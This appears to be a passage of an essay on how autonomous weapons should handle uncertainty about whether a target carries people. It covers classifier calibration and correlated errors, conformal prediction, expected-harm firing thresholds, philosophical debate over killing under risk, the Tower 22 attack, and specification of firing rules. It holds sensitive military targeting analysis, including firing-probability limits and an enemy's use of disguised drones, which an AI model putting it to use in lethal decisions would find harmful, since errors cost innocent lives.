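Models' stated confidence can be much less accurate on problems at the edge of their ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that passed an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%, and its expected calibration error was 0.513. Selection may explain part of this gap, since a model that picks problems based on its own confidence will tend to pick ones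 where it has overestimated its chances. It still did better on the problems it was more confident about, solving 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. A user could therefore have relied on its stated chances to decide which problems to try first, but not to judge how likely it was to solve them.

If a weapon fires above a fixed level of confidence, inaccurate confidence scores are dangerous even when they rank cases well, because the threshold no longer corresponds to the error rate its designers intended.

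Small models are a closer comparison for a weapon with limited computing power on board. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models on photographs of food degraded by blur, glare, compression and darkness. One model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, including severe darkness, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. The probabilities it assigned to its own words separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.92 on clear images. But in severe darkness, when most of its answers were wrong, that score fell to 0.62, which was not distinguishable from chance in the study.

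Training a model to state calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily tie its stated confidence to what it has seen. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method for training a model to give separate confidence figures for what it sees and how it reasons. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained this way. They replaced its description of an image with a different one, and its stated confidence stayed almost unchanged in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% before the calibration training. When they hid all of the model's reasoning from it, its confidence went up. A larger version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.081, which suggests that a model can score well by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without using the image in front of it.

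### Ten looks by the same sensor

When a classification is uncertain, the system can repeat it, and with a camera it can do so many times a second. Suppose the classifier on the air route labels an object uncrewed ten times in a row. After the first label, the chance that someone is on board is 50%. If the errors were independent, each further label would multiply the odds that the object is uncrewed by 19, and after ten labels the chance of a person on board would be about 1 in 323 billion.

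Now suppose that the classifier mislabels 4% of objects on every look, perhaps because of the viewing angle or an unfamiliar design, and makes independent errors on about 1% of its looks at the others. It is still right 95% of the time on a single look. But it gives ten "uncrewed" labels to about 4% of crewed objects and about 86% of uncrewed ones, so ten such labels multiply the odds that an object is uncrewed by 0.86/0.04, or roughly 22. The chance that someone is on board falls only from 50% after one label to 47% after ten. Taking the majority of a thousand looks would lower it to 44%, and more looks would hardly lower it further.

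*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. In the example ρ is about 0.79, so ten votes carry as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. If ρ were 0.2, they would carry as much as 3.6. A system that treats ten frames of video as ten independent pieces of evidence will become nearly certain whether or not it is right, so a steadily rising confidence figure is a poor reason to fire.

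Looking from a new direction or with another kind of sensor helps more, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason. Research on language models suggests that using different software on the same picture may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, against 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a plausible wrong answer that several models shared.

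Estimates of quantities show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between different models' errors on the same question, after allowing for extreme cases. These figures come from legal questions and rough estimates, so they don't apply to sensors such as radar, but they do show that systems from different makers can't be assumed to fail independently.

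### Recalibration and its limits

The simplest remedy is to collect new examples with known answers and adjust the system's confidence to match how often it is right. Guo and colleagues popularised a method called temperature scaling, which makes this adjustment with a single number, T. With only two labels, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so 99% confidence becomes 91%. The system still chooses the same label, so its accuracy doesn't change.

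In the table of 100 objects, a temperature of 2 almost exactly corrects the stated confidence of the 99% group, of which 90% were correct. But it also lowers 80% to 67% and 60% to 55%, where the system had not been overconfident. The ECE therefore rises from 0.055 to 0.064, even though the confidence that matters most for a decision to fire is much more accurate. Engineers who chose T to minimise the average error would not choose 2.

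The method assumes that the new examples come from the same conditions the system will face in use. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clear images, where the model's stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%. The correction therefore raised the model's confidence, which reduced the ECE on clear images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it in severe darkness from 0.650 to 0.756. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) also found that adjusting uncertainty estimates on familiar data can make them worse on unfamiliar data.

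Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for methods that keep models better calibrated when the data change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with changes such as new hospitals, scanners, places and base rates. Three methods reduced the loss of calibration after a shift but did not eliminate it. One was adding a small number of unrelated pictures, here photographs of textures, to the recalibration data, though this often worsened calibration on familiar images. The others were averaging several models, even though models can share errors, and starting from a model already trained on a very large collection of images.

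The main obstacle to testing a system's confidence about occupancy is finding out whether anyone was actually there. An analyst can often establish later what type of boat was in a picture, but can rarely find out whether an enemy boat that sailed away had someone below deck. An army could stage examples with its own boats, some with people aboard and some empty, but the results would apply to the enemy's boats only to the extent that the two fleets, and the ways they carry people, look alike.

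### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data, and withhold its label if not. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested this on radar profiles of targets under jamming. The system accepted 99.75% of targets of known types. Its AUROC for telling known types from unknown ones was 90.5%, meaning it would rate a random unknown target as less familiar than a random known one about nine times in ten. This is useful, but many unknown targets would still be rated as more familiar than some known ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, still lists both detecting unknown targets and producing reliable uncertainty estimates as tasks for future research.

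Some checks don't depend on the classifier. A radar operator knows the angle from which an image was taken, so Shaya suggests comparing it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the difference is large. Ferdous recommends testing whether a picture is too dark before giving it to the model. Giving a model a way to decline can also help. In the fog experiment, models chose an added option saying the image was unclear more often as accuracy fell, but one model started choosing a plain "I don't know" too late.

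All of these checks test for unusual input. They can't help with a drone boat that has a pilot lying out of sight, or a light aircraft converted into a drone, because neither looks unusual.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s, replaces the single label with a set of labels. It can be added to almost any classifier. The user picks an acceptable error rate α, and the method guarantees that:

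P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

In a common version of conformal prediction, engineers take, say, 99 objects whose occupancy they know and score each one as 1 minus the confidence that the classifier assigned to the true label. For 95% coverage, they find the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new object includes every label with a confidence of at least 30%. An object that the classifier rates as 80% uncrewed and 20% crewed gets the set {uncrewed}. One rated 65% uncrewed and 35% crewed gets {uncrewed, crewed}, which marks the object as ambiguous. The system can then abstain whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one label, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes.

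Requiring more certainty makes the prediction sets larger. At 100% coverage, every set contains every label, which *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out is useless.

The guarantee is also only an average over all objects. Over the front line, where 95% of objects are uncrewed, a system that always returned {uncrewed} would reach 95% coverage while missing every person there. Engineers can fix this by setting a separate threshold for crewed objects, using only crewed examples. At least 95% of crewed objects will then have "crewed" in their set, whatever share of all objects is crewed, as long as they resemble those examples.

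Single-label sets, the ones on which a weapon might act, can be wrong more often than the overall guarantee suggests. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 objects get both labels. Those sets can't be wrong, so if overall coverage is exactly 95%, all 50 errors fall among the other 400 objects. One in eight of the single-label sets is then wrong, though most people would take the guarantee to mean one in 20.

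The guarantee requires new objects to be exchangeable with the calibration objects, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption all too common. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost coverage without labelled examples from the new conditions, but their method produced larger sets. With only two labels, a larger set contains both, so the system declines to answer.

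Another version of conformal prediction adjusts its threshold as it goes and can cope with arbitrary changes in the data. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), it guarantees coverage only on average over a long stream of cases. To know which way to adjust, it also has to learn the true answer after each prediction, or at least after enough of them. A weather forecaster gets that answer the next day, but a weapon that has sunk a boat may never get it. Even if coverage averaged out correctly over later boats, that would not help anyone who had been on board the first.

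## Deciding whether to fire, wait or ask when the answer is uncertain

Whether to fire depends on the probability that someone is on board, but also on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and whether the system can do anything besides fire or hold fire. These other factors matter even when the probability is well calibrated.

### The simplest rule

Suppose a system can only fire at an approaching object or let it through. The object is either an uncrewed attacker or a harmless aircraft with one person on board. Let p be the probability that someone is on board, H the harm of killing that person, and M the harm of letting an uncrewed attacker through.

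Firing does harm only if someone is on board, so its expected harm is pH. Holding fire does harm only if the object is an attacker, so its expected harm is (1 − p)M. Firing has the lower expected harm when pH is less than (1 − p)M, which rearranges to:

p < M / (H + M)

If H is 1,000 times M, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If H is 100 times M, it is about 1%. In the earlier base-rate example, an object over the front line that was labelled uncrewed had a 0.28% chance of having someone on board. For the same object and sensor, the system should hold fire under the 0.1% limit but may fire under the 1% limit.

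The formula can also be used to infer how bad someone considers a death from the risk they accept. Anyone who lets a weapon fire at a 0.28% chance of killing someone is treating that death as at most 361 times as bad as letting an attacker through. In *Risky Killing*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) draws this kind of inference about a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. If she thought there was a 1% chance that anyone was there, going ahead implied that she valued avoiding a death at no more than 100 times the profit from the job. If she had heard a voice and put the chance at 80%, it implied no more than 1.25 times the profit.

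Anyone who would fire at a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone has already compared a life with a piece of equipment, and the remaining disagreement is about the ratio. Some people will object that the two can't be compared. Lazar replies in *Duty and Doubt* that if two things are truly incomparable, even a tiny chance of one is incomparable with the other. People could then never choose rationally, because almost everything they do carries some small risk of killing someone.

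M is easy to overstate, because it should include only the harm that firing would prevent. Suppose half the uncrewed objects in the area are attackers, 40% of attackers would hit something, and a shot stops 80% of those. Firing at an uncrewed object then prevents, on average, only 16% of the harm of a successful attack. If H is 100 times the harm of a successful attack, the limit falls from 1% to 0.16%, so the system should hold fire at 0.28% after all.

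### When the attacker threatens people

M grows quickly when people are in the attacker's path. In this table, H is one life.

| Expected harm if the attacker gets through | Highest p at which the rule permits firing |
|---|---|
| Equipment worth a thousandth of a life | 0.1% |
| Equipment worth a hundredth of a life | 1% |
| A one-in-ten chance of one death | 9% |
| One death | 50% |
| Three deaths | 75% |

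In the last row, a system could fire at an aircraft with a 70% chance of having an innocent pilot in it. The arithmetic is correct, since firing would cause 0.7 deaths on average and holding fire would cause 0.9. But most people would hesitate to kill someone who is probably there and has done nothing, and much of the philosophical argument is about whether that hesitation is justified.

H can also grow. If the object might be an airliner with 150 people on board, and the attacker would kill three, the limit falls from 75% to 2%. A system that reports only the probability that someone is on board leaves out the number of people, which can matter more than the probability.

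H also depends on whose deaths count. The law's proportionality rule does not count the deaths of enemy soldiers who can still fight. In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, Blum (2010) argues against treating all soldiers as legitimate targets because of their status, and calls for further limits on killing them. Suppose a boat has a 2% chance of carrying a civilian and a further 18% chance of carrying an enemy soldier. The expected loss from sinking it is 0.02 lives if only civilians count, and 0.2 if soldiers count equally. Anyone who gives soldiers' lives any weight has a reason to find out whether a lawful target is empty.

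### The value of a second look

A system that can wait can also look again. Suppose a different sensor, also right 95% of the time, examines the front-line object with a 0.28% chance of having someone on board. If the two sensors' errors are independent and the second sensor also labels the object uncrewed, that chance falls to 0.015%. When H is 1,000 times M, this changes the decision from holding fire to firing. If the second sensor labels the object crewed, the chance rises to 5% and the system still holds fire.

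The table gives the expected harm of each choice as a multiple of M.

| Choice | H is 1,000 times M | H is 100 times M |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 2.76 | 0.28 |
| Hold fire | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Look again, then decide | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The value of waiting is the difference between looking again and the best immediate choice. In the first column it is 0.81, and looking again loses nothing because the system would otherwise have held fire. In the second column, the system would otherwise have fired at once. Waiting saves 0.21, but the attacker might get through in the meantime. Looking again is still better if the delay gives an attacker less than about a 22% chance of getting through.

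These gains depend on the second look being independent of the first. With the earlier camera, which repeated most of its errors, a second "uncrewed" label would lower the probability that a human is present only from 0.28% to 0.22%. If H were 1,000 times M, the system would still have to hold fire.

A second look also doesn't help if no result could change the decision. On the air route, an object labelled uncrewed had a 50% chance of carrying someone. Another independent "uncrewed" label would lower that to 5%, still well above a limit of 1%. The system would need at least two more looks, and should start them only if it has time for both.

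A ship's gun with four seconds left to act has no time for another look, so it must act on the existing estimate of the probability that a human is present. Planners can create more time beforehand by placing sensors further out. They can also lower that probability before anything appears by keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the gun's sector.

### Warnings, lesser force and human operators

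A warning is another way to gather evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a contact is a light aircraft with a pilot, that 70% of such pilots would notice a warning and turn away, and that attack drones never do. If the contact turns away, it has a pilot. If it flies on, the probability that it has a pilot falls only to 3.2%, because some pilots miss warnings. Unlike a second look, a warning also gives the pilot a chance to get out of danger.

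Lesser force, such as jamming or warning shots, is less likely to kill anyone on board but also less likely to stop an attacker. If k is the chance that the measure kills the person on board and s the chance that it stops an attacker, the limit becomes:

p < sM / (kH + sM)

If H is 100 times M, a measure that kills an occupant 2% of the time and stops an attacker 60% of the time is better than doing nothing when p is below about 23%. For a shot that always kills and always stops the attacker, the limit is 1%. But k is easy to underestimate, because lesser force can also do harm indirectly. Jamming may have done so near Grozny by making the Azerbaijani airliner harder to identify.

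Asking a human helps when the person has information or judgment that the system lacks. An officer who can telephone an air traffic controller may be able to resolve the uncertainty immediately. An operator who sees only the system's own label, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, delays the decision and adds little to it.

The link to the operator may also fail. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a hypothetical drone that normally confirms targets with its own cameras, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses contact, evidence from its cameras alone may not justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. Withdrawing is a good default for a drone hunting vehicles, since it can usually do so without much loss. A gun defending a ship cannot withdraw, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when it cannot reach its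 operator.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported officials' preliminary explanation that nobody tried to shoot it down because the troops may have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time. About a week later, The Intercept (2024) cited another preliminary finding, that the military had never detected the drone.

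The Army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, supports neither account fully. Shortly after 5:30 a.m., the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed. Nobody tried to identify the unknown object, and about four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters and wounded more than 70 people. The team told investigators they hadn't seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

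Suppose the team had noticed the object and thought it was 95% likely to be the American drone. No one was on board either way, so a mistaken shot would have destroyed only a drone. Firing would have been right if letting an attacker through was more than 19 times as bad as losing a drone. An attack on a base where most of the 350 troops were asleep easily meets that test, even allowing for the chance that the attacker would miss.

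But the team could not have shot it down. Four months earlier, the Army command for the Middle East had denied the base an air-defence system that could have done so, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The base had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones. The command had also refused the base's request for a better radar.

The team could still have turned the camera, tried the electronic equipment or ordered everyone to take cover. Nobody needed to work out what the object was before ordering people to take cover, and the troops would have lost some sleep if it had turned out to be friendly. Investigators blamed the failure to give that order partly on having an enlisted leader in charge instead of an officer, which left the crew unsure of its authority.

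Alarms don't always save people either. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to Particle.news' *Survivors Say Kuwait Base Was Not Fortified*, about 60 people had gone to a bunker after a missile alarm and returned to work after the all-clear. The drone struck about half an hour later.

These attacks show how large M can be, so it is a bad rule to treat holding fire on ambiguous targets as automatically safe. They are weaker evidence against sparing aircraft that may have pilots, because the problem at Tower 22 was that nobody examined the object, and concern for a possible pilot played no part.

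### Presuming that someone is on board

Under a presumption of human presence, a system would treat every platform as crewed until it had strong enough evidence that nobody was aboard. This resembles the legal presumption of civilian status, but it concerns whether people are present rather than who they are. Somebody still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the system may fire only if p is below 0.5%, whatever the attacker threatens.

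This presumption is sometimes less strict than weighing the harms. When H is 1,000 times M, the presumption permits firing at a p of 0.28%, and weighing the harms doesn't. But when the attacker threatens three lives, weighing the harms permits firing at any p up to 75%, while the presumption still permits it only up to 0.5%. The presumption therefore adds the most protection for strangers when the defenders face the greatest threat.

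A fixed limit has an advantage if frightened people judge badly. The crew of the USS Gettysburg expected missiles and thought all friendly aircraft had landed. People in that position are likely to set M too high and p too low, and under cost-weighing both errors make them more willing to fire. A fixed limit removes the effect of overestimating M, but not of underestimating p.

A strict presumption can lead to many deaths. If there is a 98% chance that an object is an uncrewed attacker that would kill three people, and a 2% chance that it instead has a pilot, the presumption requires holding fire. Holding fire would result in 2.94 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 from firing.

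In *Killing in the Fog of War*, the legal scholar Adil Haque (2012) argues against the "Balancing Approach", in which the certainty required before firing depends entirely on the balance of harms. He says it ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. When the stakes are high enough, it would let soldiers deliberately kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. The 75% limit for three deaths is an example of what he objects to.

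Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may never intentionally kill someone without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, he describes this minimum as a belief based on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Above the minimum, the certainty required depends on how much harm each error would cause, with extra weight against killing.

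Haque applies this to an American-led airstrike that destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul in 2015 and killed four people. Analysts had watched the homes by drone for 95 minutes over three days. They saw unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles and took this as a sign that Islamic State fighters were controlling access. Haque objects that civilians open gates too, and that evidence equally consistent with civilians and fighters does not help an attacker verify the target.

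Evidence that is equally likely whether or not someone is on board does not change the odds, however much of it there is. Slow, low flight, for example, does little to distinguish a crewed ultralight from an attack drone. A system should count a reading as evidence that nobody is on board only if empty platforms produce it more often than occupied ones.

Haque writes about whether a person is a civilian, so his minimum applies most directly to a light aircraft or a fishing boat, where anyone on board is likely to be a civilian. It doesn't forbid firing at a fighter aircraft that may have an enemy pilot. The minimum is also fairly low, because a preponderance of the evidence can leave a 40% chance of being wrong. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the extra weight against killing.

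With that weight added to the formula, the limit becomes M / (wH + M), where killing someone is w times as bad as letting someone die. With three lives at stake and w at 10, the limit falls from 75% to 23%. In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) disputes this part of Haque's view. She accepts a preponderance of the evidence as the minimum, but argues that raising the standard above that because doing harm is worse than allowing it counts the difference twice. Even if it doesn't, she gives the difference little weight, because soldiers have special duties to protect each other.

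The double-counting charge is hard to accept for an unknown aircraft. A minimum forbids some shots altogether, but it doesn't settle how much more weight to give a 40% chance of killing an innocent pilot than a 1% chance. Soldiers have duties to each other, but the pilot never agreed to be put at risk for them.

Lazar rejects fixed thresholds more generally. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2017) argues that a standard for killing modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials faces insurmountable obstacles, and that people who believe in moral duties can use decision theory instead. *Duty and Doubt* also objects that the result of applying a threshold can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a system ignores any possibility below 1%, and there is a 2.4% chance that someone is on a boat. If the designers list a pilot, a passenger and a casualty separately, at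 0.8% each, the system ignores all three. A presumption of human presence avoids this problem if it always applies to the single question of whether anyone is on board.

Lazar thinks people should count moral differences, such as the one between killing and letting die, when judging how bad each harm is, and then weight each harm by its probability. He also thinks that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely it seemed beforehand. The demolition worker shows more disrespect for whoever is inside if she goes ahead at an 80% chance that someone is there than at a 1% chance. She also shows that she would have gone ahead at any lower probability, which leaves that person's survival more dependent on luck. A weapon's firing threshold makes this readiness explicit, because a limit of 75% is a standing decision to fire at every contact below it.

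This makes H rise with p, but not enough to remove Haque's worry. In Lazar's illustrative numbers, the wrongness of killing an innocent person doubles as the probability of innocence goes from zero to one. If it also doubled as the probability that someone is on board went from zero to one, the limit for three deaths would fall only from 75% to 65%. The extra weight on killing matters much more. Lazar warns that without some theory of this kind, future AI agents will all be consequentialists, meaning that they will judge acts only by their outcomes, as an agent using the unweighted formula would.

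Any fixed probability limit also seems arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks how an act could be entirely acceptable at 27% and strictly forbidden at 28%. Demanding certainty would forbid nearly everything. For people who believe in absolute duties, he derives a limit of 50% in the simplest case.

When the argument is applied to an unknown aircraft, sparing an innocent pilot is the best possible outcome, killing one is the worst, and gains and losses of equipment fall in between. If p is at least 50%, holding fire is at least as likely as firing to produce an outcome at or above any given level, and more likely for some levels. If p is below 50%, firing is more likely to produce an outcome at least as good as stopping an attacker without killing anyone, so the argument no longer rules out firing.

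Tarsney also discusses acts whose risks are each below the limit but together exceed it, which is a serious problem for a weapon that fires often. If a system with a 1% limit fires at 100 objects, each with an independent 0.9% chance of having someone on board, it has about a 60% chance of killing at least one person. Weighing the harm of firing against the harm of not firing handles repetition better because it adds up the harms on both sides. Firing at all 905 objects labelled uncrewed over the front line would on average hit 2.5 occupied ones and stop 902.5 attackers. That is worthwhile if H is 100 times M, but not if it is 1,000 times M.

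The most defensible rule probably combines weighing the harms of firing against those of waiting with a fixed ceiling on the probability that a human is present. A system would count killing as considerably worse than letting die, and would never fire above the ceiling. When firing would protect only equipment, weighing the harms already rules it out unless that probability is very low, so the ceiling hardly matters. When firing would protect lives, a ceiling as low as 0.5% would sacrifice too many defenders, while 50% seems too lenient towards killing people who have done nothing. The philosophical arguments don't determine a number between them.

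### Enemies who take advantage of restraint

An enemy who knew about the presumption could put people on its attack craft or make empty ones look crewed. The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) describe a similar practice on land in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. Armed groups that are weaker in conventional fighting have learned that they are harder to target if they don't distinguish themselves from civilians, especially when their enemy is committed to obeying the law. Some also deliberately fight near civilians.

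Armies use uncrewed craft largely to avoid risking their own soldiers. Putting a soldier aboard defeats that purpose, and anyone aboard a drone that explodes on impact will die. It would also gain the attacker little more than a delay, because the defender's human operator could still order fire on the craft. Using civilians as shields is harder to counter. It is illegal, but the civilians keep their legal protection, and a decent defender will sometimes hold fire because of them.

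Imitation is cheaper, and it affects the two rules differently. In the front-line example, an object that looked crewed had a 50% chance of having someone on board. If the enemy disguises 40% of its drones well enough that they always look crewed, that chance falls to about 10%, because most objects that look crewed are then drones. If each attacker would kill one person, the unweighted rule permits firing at all 456 objects that look crewed, including 47 or 48 with people on board.

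The enemy's deception therefore puts real pilots in greater danger under cost-weighing, and puts the defenders in greater danger under a fixed presumption, because the system then holds fire against the disguised drones as well. Either way, the added risk falls on people who had no part in the deception. The objection is a good argument against a presumption that depends only on whether an aircraft looks crewed, but it doesn't show that cost-weighing is fairer.

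Defenders can reduce the problem by relying on evidence that the enemy doesn't control, such as their own flight schedules or a call to an air traffic controller. Devitt points out that adversaries will try to deceive autonomous weapons, and argues that a weapon's beliefs must track the facts. In one of Devitt's examples, a false data feed shows civilians in front of a building, and by coincidence some really are there. A system that held fire because of the feed would spare them by luck. It would also hold fire if the feed showed civilians when nobody was there, and an enemy could just as easily make the feed show an empty street.

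Enemies can exploit confusion even without such a presumption. The Washington Post reported that the militants who attacked Tower 22 may have timed their drone to strike while an American one was landing. A system without safeguards for people on board would still have had to tell the two drones apart.

### Machines with no life to lose

A soldier who waits for a better look may die, but Haque thinks soldiers must accept as much risk as it takes to reach the required certainty, and hold their fire if they won't. Once they reach it, they must take further precautions unless doing so would increase the risk to themselves by substantially more than it would reduce the risk to civilians. That exception hardly applies when only a machine is in danger, so the machine should move closer, wait longer and, if necessary, let the other side shoot first.

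The formula gives the same answer. Suppose a fast boat approaches a patrol vessel, with a 5% chance that it carries a fisherman and a 95% chance that it is an explosive drone. If the attack would kill one sailor on the vessel, the unweighted limit is 50% and the sailor may fire. If the vessel is uncrewed and worth a thousandth of a life, the limit is 0.1% and it should hold fire, even though it will probably be destroyed.

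An armed force might reply that losing machines eventually leads to deaths, since a lost patrol boat can't warn a convoy or rescue a pilot. If the boat's loss had a 1% chance of leading to a death elsewhere, the limit would rise about tenfold, to 1.1%, but the boat would still have to hold fire at 5%. Only a much stronger link between its loss and someone's death would justify firing at that level, and the force should be able to explain that link.

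Many autonomous weapons protect people directly. A close-in gun defends sailors whose lives are at risk, and those lives matter no less because a machine is defending them. Ferzan's point about soldiers' duties to each other applies to the sailors but not to the gun, which has no life to protect.

Haste is also harder to excuse in a machine than in a soldier. Lazar notes that artificial agents have no emotions, so fear and panic can't distort their decisions, and that they can process more information than people within a narrow field. People make allowances for a frightened soldier who has seconds to decide, but they have less reason to make them for a threshold that someone chose months earlier in an office.

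American policy doesn't reflect this difference, since the Pentagon's 2023 directive relaxes the review of supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. Those weapons should have the strictest limits on firing at anything that might have someone on board, because they are often protecting only a machine.

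## Specifying, training and testing restraint under uncertainty

The order "Do not attack if someone may be on board" is sensible for a person but too vague for a machine to apply or a tester to check. Someone may be on board almost anything large enough to hold a person, so the order rules out nearly every attack if read strictly and hardly any if read loosely. Engineers have to specify what the system reports, what evidence it may use, how long a finding stays valid and what happens when the system can't contact a human.

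### A rule that a tester can check

A workable rule classifies each object as crewed, uncrewed or unknown. Every object starts as unknown, and the weapon may fire by itself only at an object classified as uncrewed.

"Crewed" and "unknown" should be separate categories, even though the weapon holds fire in both cases, because they require different next steps. An unknown object calls for another look, a warning or a question to an operator. If the object is crewed, a person must decide whether the target is lawful and whether attacking it justifies killing someone. Merging the categories would also hide faults, because a system that recognises pilots and a system that recognises nothing would both hold fire, and their logs would look the same.

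The rule also has to list the evidence that can move an object out of "unknown".

| Evidence | Finding it can support |
|---|---|
| Positive identification of a type too small to hold a person | Uncrewed |
| A clear view of every place a person could be, with nobody there | Uncrewed, for a limited time |
| A detection of a person on board | Crewed |
| A match with a scheduled passenger flight | Crewed |
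| No transponder reply, no radio reply, or slow and low flight | None |
| No person detected by a sensor that could not have shown one | None |

The list deliberately sets a higher standard of evidence for "uncrewed" than for "crewed". One detection of a person is enough to label an object "crewed", but labelling it "uncrewed" requires evidence that would have been different if someone had been there. If the evidence conflicts, the object goes back to "unknown".

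A finding that a missile has no room for a pilot never expires. A finding that an aircraft in flight is uncrewed normally holds until it lands, since nobody can climb aboard in the air. Boats and ground robots are harder because they can pick someone up at any stop. In the earlier example of a drone boat that performs one rescue in 1,200 hours at sea, the chance that someone has come aboard since the last clear look grows by about 1/1,200 an hour. If the weapon may fire only when the chance that someone is aboard is below 0.5%, the finding that the boat is empty expires after six hours. If an aircraft has just crashed nearby and rescues are happening once every two hours, it expires after 36 seconds. A fixed time limit would therefore be too long when someone is most likely to be aboard, so the rule must also list events that cancel the finding, such as a stop beside wreckage.

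Together, these conditions give a rule like this:

fire only if finding = uncrewed, and evidence is on the list, and finding has not expired, and the target is the object examined, and no cancelling event has occurred

A tester can check each condition against the system's log without having to judge whether the shot was wise.

### When the link to a human fails

A weapon that loses its communications link can no longer refer unknown objects to anyone. The simplest safe principle is that losing the link must never expand what the weapon may attack on its own. Otherwise, jamming by either side could loosen the limits on its attacks.

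American policy applies a version of this to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose new targets after its communications fail. The ICRC wants any autonomous weapon whose user cannot intervene to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

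Armed forces want autonomy partly because enemies jam radio links, so they may object that this principle lets an enemy disarm a weapon by jamming its link. This is only partly true, because a weapon without a link could still attack missiles and small drones that it had positively identified. It could not attack when human presence was unknown, which is when it most needed help. It could keep using findings that an operator made before the link failed until those findings expired.

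### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a weapon is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed with US Army funding. He described it in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

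The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. Its constraints are prohibitions and obligations written in formal logic. The robot may use lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation, usually from the rules of engagement, requires it. If the shot is permitted, another step searches for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least civilian harm. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack.

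This design holds fire by default, which suits a machine that has no life of its own to protect. Its weakness is in the first step of Arkin's procedure, which requires that the target be "sufficiently discriminated". The prototype largely took that judgement as given. If the perception software reports an empty drone when there is a pilot inside, the governor will correctly apply its constraints to false information.

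Later work has strengthened the part Arkin already built. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that the control program of a simulated uncrewed aircraft would follow its ranking of ethical principles. Other researchers have built "shields", which block or correct a learning system's actions when they would break a formal rule. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed the more modest aim of building a weapon that recognises a few protected things, such as the red cross or a clear surrender, and does not attack them. In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the ASIMOV programme to find ways to measure whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult military tasks.

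These methods can prove that a weapon never fires at an object it has marked "unknown", but not that it marks objects correctly, which depends on training and testing.

### Training data without the answers

Training a network to judge occupancy requires examples labelled according to whether a person was actually on board. Such labels are scarce because the image collections described earlier record only the type of object in each picture.

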